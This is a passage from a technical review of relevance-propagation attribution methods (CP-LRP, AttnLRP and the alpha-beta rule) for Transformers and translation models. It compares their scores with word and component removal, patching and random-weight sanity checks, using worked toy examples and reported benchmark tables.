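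Lee and Millan Arias checked the program on 15 architectures, including Whisper, an encoder-decoder model for speech, and found that it had a rule for 99.92% of 31,465 recorded operations. This coverage means that the program can run on these models, but not that its scores are right. They also report a faithfulness score of 1.77 for an image classifier, compared with 1.69 for a specialised program, and equivalent performance on a vision Transformer.

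Working with single operations makes the scores depend more on how the model is coded. Lee and Millan Arias introduce the promise system with a rule that divides the relevance of a sum in proportion to the absolute sizes of its terms. In the first section's small network, the same division gave h1 and h2 scores of 2 and 1 instead of the basic rule's 6 and −3, so h2 appeared to support the output when it actually opposed it. A program that used the absolute rule for additions and the basic rule for linear layers could give either result, depending on whether the code computes the logit with additions or a linear layer. If the finished program uses the absolute rule for residual connections, every block that opposed the output will appear to have supported it.

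### Tests on encoder-decoder models

Ali and colleagues tested CP-LRP only on classifiers of text, images and molecules. *AttnLRP* compares the two sets of rules on an encoder-decoder model, Flan-T5-XL. The model answered questions about a passage, and an explanation counted as correct if its most relevant token was part of the answer in the passage. The same test covered Mixtral, a decoder-only language model that routes each token to only some of its feed-forward networks.

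| Method | Flan-T5-XL | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 3% | 3% |
| Input times gradient | 60% | 56% |
| CP-LRP | 91% | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 94% | 96% |

The choice of attention rule made little difference in the encoder-decoder model. In Mixtral, replacing CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, and adding AttnLRP's rules for the gated feed-forward networks and routing raised it to 96%. More than half of the improvement came from the rules for components other than attention. The test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model may use other parts of the passage to find the answer, as the paper acknowledges.

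DynamicLRP reached 95% on the same question-answering data with the smaller Flan-T5-large. The study of gender-neutral translation described earlier applied AttnLRP's rules to instruction-tuned language models and compared parts of the prompt with one another.

The results for Flan-T5-XL apply only partly to translation. The model has an encoder and a decoder, like Voita's, but the researchers explained only the first token of each answer. At that step the decoder has not yet generated any text, so the test measures how well the rules find the right place in the source, but not how they divide relevance between the source and the target prefix.

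## Testing relevance against the removal of words and components

A question-answering test shows whether relevance is assigned to the words where a person would look for the answer. An experimenter can test whether the model's output depends on a word by deleting it, running the model again and comparing the change in the logit with the word's relevance.

### Removing words from the small network

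With a = 2 and b = 1, the small network's logit is 3. Setting a to zero gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 3, so the logit falls by 4, to −1. Setting b to zero gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, so the logit rises by 1, to 4.

| | a (source word) | b (earlier output word) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the logit after removal | 4 | −1 |
| Basic rule | 4 | −1 |
| Alpha-beta rule (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |

The basic rule matches both removal effects, while the alpha-beta rule again counts b as support.

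*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* notes that relevance scores and removal effects are the same in a purely linear network. The small network contains two ReLUs, but neither clips its input as a or b falls to zero, so the network behaves linearly over that range. Real translation models are not guaranteed to behave this way when a word or component is removed.

The two measures can come apart when two words each suffice for the same choice. In the "York" example, "niuyue" and "New" might each be enough. A function with this property is

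y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), with a = b = 1.

Its value is 2 − 1 = 1. If either word is set to zero, the value is 1 − 0, which is still 1. It falls to 0 only when both words are set to zero.

Suppose we pass a relevance of 1 back through this function with the basic rule. The two ReLUs contribute 2 and −1 to the output, so they receive those amounts of relevance. The 2 splits equally between a and b. If we leave the bias of −1 out of the division, the other ReLU's −1 also splits equally, and each word ends up with 1 − ½ = ½. The alpha-beta rule also gives each word ½, even though removing either word alone doesn't change the output.

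That half has a causal interpretation. If we remove the two words one after the other, the first removal has no effect and the second lowers the output by 1, so each word accounts for ½ when averaged over both orders. But someone who sees 50% next to "niuyue" will probably conclude that the model might have written something else without that word, which would be false here.

Two other functions produce the same scores at a = b = 1:

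| Function | Relevance of each word, bias left out | Relevance of each word, bias counted | Fall after removing one word | Fall after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1): either word suffices | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2: each word adds half | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1): both words are necessary | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting the bias, as Bach and colleagues do, makes the basic rule's scores match the effect of removing single words in all three rows. But in the top row the bias absorbs all the relevance, leaving none from which to calculate shares. In the bottom row the words' scores add up to 2, so dividing by the total turns them back into one half each. The alpha-beta rule ignores negative terms, so it gives one half in every row however the bias is treated. Shares of 50% each therefore don't show whether the model needed both words, either word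 or a bit of each.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that supports a similar, more general point. A method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input if the method is both complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output, which is called conservation in LRP. Linear means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. The alpha-beta rule is not linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the table shows that it has the same problem.

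### Limits of removal

Removal effects have problems of their own, and they are not a perfect standard against which to judge relevance.

Removing a word means putting something in its place, even if only a vector of zeros, and the result depends on the replacement. In the small network, setting a to 0 lowers the logit by 4, setting it to 1 lowers the logit by 2, and setting it to 3 raises the logit by 2. In the "York" example, blanking out "niuyue" tests whether the model can finish the city's name without help from the source. Replacing it with the Chinese name of another city tests whether the model would follow the source when it conflicts with the prefix. A model could write "York" in one case and not in the other.

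The measured effect of removing a component also depends on whether the test uses the chosen word's logit or its probability. Setting a to zero lowers the word's probability from 0.84 to 0.11. Setting b to zero raises the word's logit by 1 but its probability only from 0.84 to 0.87, because it also raises the logit of the third vocabulary item by 2.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, give an idea of how much harm the unusual inputs discussed earlier can do. For each decision of a German-English Transformer, they kept only one source word and one word of the target prefix, and masked the rest. With the best of four ways of choosing the two words, the model's perplexity on its own original choices was 54.3, about as uncertain as if it were picking among 54 equally likely words. A new model trained on these two-word inputs reached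 5.5. The two words evidently contained a good deal of information about the choice, but the original model could not use it in this unfamiliar form. Removing a single word from a long sentence is milder and should do less damage, but some of any measured effect may still come from the unfamiliarity of the input.

Finally, words interact, as in the three functions above. Arora and colleagues point out that a full causal account of n components would need an intervention on every subset, or 2ⁿ forward passes. For 20 source tokens and 10 prefix tokens, that is more than a billion passes to explain one output word. Removing tokens one at a time takes only 30 passes, but it can't distinguish a word that does nothing from a word that has a substitute.

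### Relevance and removal in BERT

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares relevance with removal effects in BERT, a Transformer encoder. The researchers used two versions of the 12-layer model fine-tuned to judge film reviews, one on single sentences from the SST data set and the other on longer reviews from IMDB. They hid one token at a time with the attention mask and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. Within each review, they calculated the correlation between these changes and the scores of an explanation method.

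A deletion test removes many tokens from the same text, first from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order, and measures the model's output along the way. If the explanation is good, the output should drop quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The deletion score is the difference between the outputs in the two runs.

| Scores | Correlation with removal effects, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
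|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention weights multiplied through the layers | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| The removal effects themselves | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, relevance scores from CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, agree with the effects of removal much better than those from AttnLRP. On IMDB the two methods are practically equal. Even the highest correlation, 0.52 for CP-LRP on SST, means that relevance accounts for only about 27% of the variation in removal effects (the square of the correlation). For the other three LRP correlations, the share is 5% to 7%.

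Correlation is also a lenient standard, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. If removing three words has effects of 4, −1 and 0, scores of 5, 0 and 1 correlate perfectly with those effects, even though the opposing word gets a neutral score of 0. So the correlation of 0.52 doesn't show that CP-LRP can distinguish support from opposition.

The researchers next applied CP-LRP's treatment of attention in some layers and AttnLRP's in the rest:

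| Layers with constant attention weights | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

They conclude that holding the weights constant helps most in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this strongly. Changing layer 10 alone raises the correlation to 0.32, more than changing any other single layer. The IMDB results support it much less. The highest correlation there, 0.30, comes from changing the first seven to nine layers, and changing only the last two makes the agreement worse.

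The researchers blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on slopes. A slope describes the effect of a very small change in a match score, whereas removing a token is a large change. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that attention weights are unimportant. In the previous section's attention example, b mattered only because it directed attention, and both methods gave it too little relevance. On SST, including AttnLRP's estimate of such effects gives worse scores overall than leaving it out, perhaps because the effects are usually small or because the estimate is poor.

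According to the paper, CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP on deletion tests, but its figures show this only for SST, where the difference of 0.04 is too small to rank the methods. Using AttnLRP's treatment in the first layer and CP-LRP's in the other eleven gives a deletion score of 0.98, so changing one layer affects the score by more than the gap between the two methods. On IMDB, CP-LRP does better on both tests.

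In the bottom row of the methods table, an explanation that reproduced the removal effects exactly would have had a deletion score of 3.14 on IMDB, less than half the score of either LRP method. A long review tends to repeat its verdict in different words, so removing any one of them may change little, just as in the function where either word suffices. The effects of single removals are then a poor guide to which words to delete together. The experimenters deleted IMDB tokens in blocks of 16, which makes the difference between single and joint removal even larger.

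Removal effects are better than relevance scores at identifying unimportant words. On SST, when the least important tokens were removed first, the average output stayed at 1.11 with removal effects, compared with 1.00 for CP-LRP and 0.88 for AttnLRP. The relevance methods were better at identifying important tokens. Removing those first lowered the output to 0.05 with AttnLRP and 0.22 with CP-LRP, compared with 0.33 with removal effects. Low agreement with removal effects therefore doesn't always indicate a fault in the relevance scores.

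The results were worse for the paper's small digit classifier, where leaving the softmax out of attention was not enough to make relevance scores agree with the effects of removing single pixels. AttnLRP's scores had almost no correlation with those effects, at 0.07 for one order of multiplication and −0.07 for the other. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation was −0.37.

These results don't apply directly to the source share, because BERT reads a single text and has no target prefix, and the experiments did not include the alpha-beta rule that Voita and colleagues used.

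### Tests on translation models

Two studies compare explanation methods on translation models with the help of a second model. Neither of them tests relevance propagation.

Li and colleagues reason that if an explanation picks out the right words, another model should be able to predict the translation model's choice from those words alone. At each decoding step, an explanation method selects the k most important words from the source and the k most important from the prefix. A new network learns to predict the chosen output word from this selection, and its perplexity on unseen data measures the explanation method's fidelity. The measure ideally requires the best possible network. Li and colleagues tried three designs, which all ranked the explanation methods in the same order.

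The methods were:

- Removal: the fall in the chosen word's probability when a zero vector replaces a word's embedding.
- Gradient size: the sum of the absolute slopes of the probability with respect to the word's embedding.
- Attention weights.
- Gradient times input, added up over the word's embedding.

The table gives perplexities, where lower is better, for Transformers with one word from each side. The IWSLT data sets have 167,000 to 237,000 sentence pairs. The WMT sets have 4.5 to 40.8 million, from which Li and colleagues used samples of a million.

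| Translation into English | Removal | Gradient size | Attention | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT German | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |
| IWSLT Chinese | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.8 | 180.9 |
| IWSLT French | 4.6 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 155.4 |
| WMT German | 5.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 197.4 |
| WMT Chinese | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| WMT French | 4.1 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 163.7 |

Removal came first in all six tasks by a wide margin. Its patterns were also more regular, with fewer different combinations of selected words and output word. On the small German-English set, it produced 1.62 million combinations, compared with 1.89 million for gradient size and 2.62 million for gradient times input. Li and colleagues suggest that this regularity may be one reason for its success, since recurring patterns are easier to learn.

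Gradient times input is the method in this comparison most closely related to LRP, and it performs terribly. This is a reason for caution about LRP, but it doesn't show that LRP would fail too, because LRP's later rules depart from the gradient at the operations where the gradient goes wrong, such as layer normalisation. Li and colleagues cite Ding and colleagues' relevance method, which was three years old at the time, and a causal framework that David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2017 for explaining sequence-to-sequence models as black boxes, but they test neither.

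Fidelity in this sense differs slightly from faithfulness, because the new network can use any word that correlates with the choice, whether or not the translation model relied on it. For example, "New" is a good clue to "York" even if the translation model relied on "niuyue" to produce it. The explanation method also has access to the model's chosen word when selecting words, so the selection itself may reveal information about it. And because the test always takes equal numbers of words from the source and the prefix, it can't show which side mattered more.

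Li and colleagues compared their ranking of explanation methods with one based on word alignment, in which human annotators mark which source word corresponds to each output word. Removal did best on both measures. On the large Chinese-English data, attention matched the annotators' alignments better than gradient size did (an error rate of 42.1% against 49.3%), but gradient size had better fidelity. Alignment also can't be used to test explanations of output words that have no counterpart in the source, which made up between 4.7% and 9.2% of the words in their test sets. For these words, relevance to the prefix may be most of the explanation.

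Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, judge an explanation by how much it helps a student model. They used two trained translation models, Marian-MT and the much larger mBART, as teachers. For every sentence pair, each of eight methods produced a map of scores linking source words to output words. They then trained the student, a new Transformer, on 220,000 sentence pairs and fed the maps into its encoder's attention. The most successful version multiplied the match scores by the map. The table gives the student's BLEU score for German-English.

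| Source of the maps | Marian-MT as teacher | mBART as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 32.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 28.4 |
| Gradient size | 33.8 | 28.4 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 28.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 |

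Value zeroing removes a token inside the attention layer by setting its value vector to zero while leaving all queries and keys unchanged. It then measures how much the direction of the layer's output changes. It is closely related to CP-LRP, which also follows only the values. In the previous section's attention example, zeroing the value of a would lower the logit by 3 and zeroing that of c would change nothing, which matches CP-LRP's scores. Neither method captures a word's influence on where attention goes. Value zeroing's good result here makes CP-LRP look promising for translation, but CP-LRP would still need to be tested.

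An improvement of 20 BLEU points is too large for a student with 220,000 training pairs to have gained from explanation alone. Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculate the maps from the finished translation, usually the human one, and the student receives them at test time too. The maps therefore carry information about the answer, such as which source words correspond to each position in the translation. The researchers acknowledge this, call it an oracle setting and use the scores only to rank the methods.

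The ranking may still favour maps that are easy to use over maps that are faithful. The student takes in the maps through its attention, which could give an advantage to maps made from attention weights. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another network to reproduce each kind of map from the sentence pair, and the maps it reproduced most accurately also helped the student most. A faithful map of a complicated decision might be hard to reproduce and rank low for that reason.

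Where the maps are used also matters. Most maps made the translations worse when the researchers fed them into the decoder's attention to the source, even though one would expect links between source and output words to be useful there. The researchers suspect that the maps stop fitting as soon as the student writes a word that differs from the intended translation. Preparing the maps would also have hidden differences between LRP rules, because it rescales each output word's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. In the small network, the basic rule's scores of 4 and −1 would become 1 and 0, as would the alpha-beta rule's scores of 2 and 1.

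### Heads, neurons and other components

Removal can also test the relevance of components inside a network. Setting h1 to zero lowers the small network's logit by 6, and setting h2 to zero raises it by 3. The basic rule's relevances of 6 and −3 again match these effects. The alpha-beta rule's relevances of 3 and 0 miss the effect of h2.

Researchers often use activation patching instead of setting a component to zero. Patching replaces the component's value with the one it had on another input. Suppose the other input has a = 2 and b = 2, so that h2 is 6. Replacing the original 3 with 6 lowers the logit from 3 to 0. So h2 counts against the chosen word when compared with zero, but in favour of it when compared with the other input. Both answers are valid, but an ordinary relevance score can match only the comparison with zero.

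A small change adapts relevance to patching. One multiplies the slope by the difference between the two values instead of by the value itself:

score = (value on this input − value on the other input) · slope of the output.

For h2 this gives (3 − 6) · (−1) = 3, which is the fall in the logit. In a deep network the result is an approximation, and the ordinary slope can give a poor one. Arora and colleagues describe relevance patching (RelP), a method from 2025, as this formula with the ordinary slopes replaced by modified ones. They apply AttnLRP to components in the same way. As with words, the approach is attractive because it is fast.

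Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, checked a closely related method against exact patching. Their backward pass starts from the output weights of the chosen word, handles the softmax as AttnLRP does, and divides the rest between values, queries and keys in fixed proportions. They scored all 1,024 attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 200 sentences where the model must supply the correct one of two names.

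| Comparison with exact patching | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all heads | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation over all heads | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation over heads with a real effect | 0.905 |
| Agreement on whether such a head helps or hinders | 100% |
| Overlap between the two lists of the top 20 heads | 70% |

The low rank correlation over all heads matters little, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. But the 0.905 somewhat overstates how well the fast method works, because identifying the heads with a real effect requires doing the patching first. Someone using only the fast method would get 14 of the top 20 heads right without knowing which ones.

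The results are still much better than those for words in BERT, but the two studies differ in model, task and method, so this doesn't show that relevance works better for heads than for words. In another experiment, Jantsch and colleagues varied how the score is divided between the content of a computation, such as attention values, and its control, such as queries, keys and gates. Scores for input words did best in deletion tests when 50% to 70% went through content, while scores for components did best with about 20%. The best division therefore depends on whether one is ranking words or components, and the equal split used in AttnLRP is a compromise.

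The same study contains evidence that negative contributions matter in large models. Jantsch and colleagues switched off all components of the model and restored them in order of their scores. Restoring a tiny fraction raised the probability of the right name above 140% of its normal value, and the probability fell again as the opposing components were restored. A rule that counts only positive contributions could not identify those components, because it would give them no negative scores.

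Arora and colleagues tested AttnLRP and several other methods on a benchmark of language-model tasks. The benchmark leaves the highest-ranked components unchanged, patches all the others with values from another input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the original answer remains. AttnLRP ranked components similarly to the stronger methods, including exact patching. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differed from these mainly for feed-forward blocks and hardly for attention heads.

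Their own method outperformed all of them. It learns a ranking by gradient descent while patching many components at once, leaving a different number intact at each training step. It has an advantage in this test because its training closely resembles the benchmark. But it also beat exact patching of single components, which fits the IMDB result that the effect of removing one part doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many.

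For translation models, the nearest equivalent is the removal of attention heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) ranked encoder heads by relevance and also pruned heads. Arora and colleagues count it among the studies that learn a mask, a set of numbers that switch parts of the network on or off, while trying to preserve performance. Ranking and pruning are separate procedures, so if the heads that survive pruning are the ones with high relevance, that is some evidence that the model depends on them. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because if two heads do the same job, pruning can remove one with little loss even though high relevance may be correct for both in the intact model.

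### Random weights

Experimenters can also leave the input intact, replace trained weights with random numbers, and calculate the explanation again. If the heat map looks the same as before, it can't depend much on what the model learned. Such sanity checks, which *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* credits to Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018), are now among the standard tests of faithfulness.

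The positive-only alpha-beta rule is vulnerable to this check. Suppose the small network's output weights change from 2 and −1 to 0.5 and −1.7, with everything below them unchanged:

| | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | −3.6 |
| Fall after removing a, b | 4, −1 | 1, −4.6 |
| Basic rule: a, b | 4, −1 | 1, −4.6 |
| Alpha-beta shares: a, b | 67%, 33% | 67%, 33% |

The basic rule reflects the change exactly, but the alpha-beta shares stay the same, as they did earlier when only h2's weight changed. They would change only if a weight changed sign.

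An unchanged heat map can be correct, though. With output weights of 4 and −2, the removal effects would be 8 and −2, in the same proportion as before, so a faithful explanation should give the same shares. A Transformer with random weights also still carries each word's embedding upwards through its residual connections, so its explanation may rightly resemble the original in some respects. A fairer test compares each explanation with the removal effects in the network it is meant to explain. The alpha-beta rule still fails that test here, because b is by far the more influential word in the altered network but gets half as much relevance as a.
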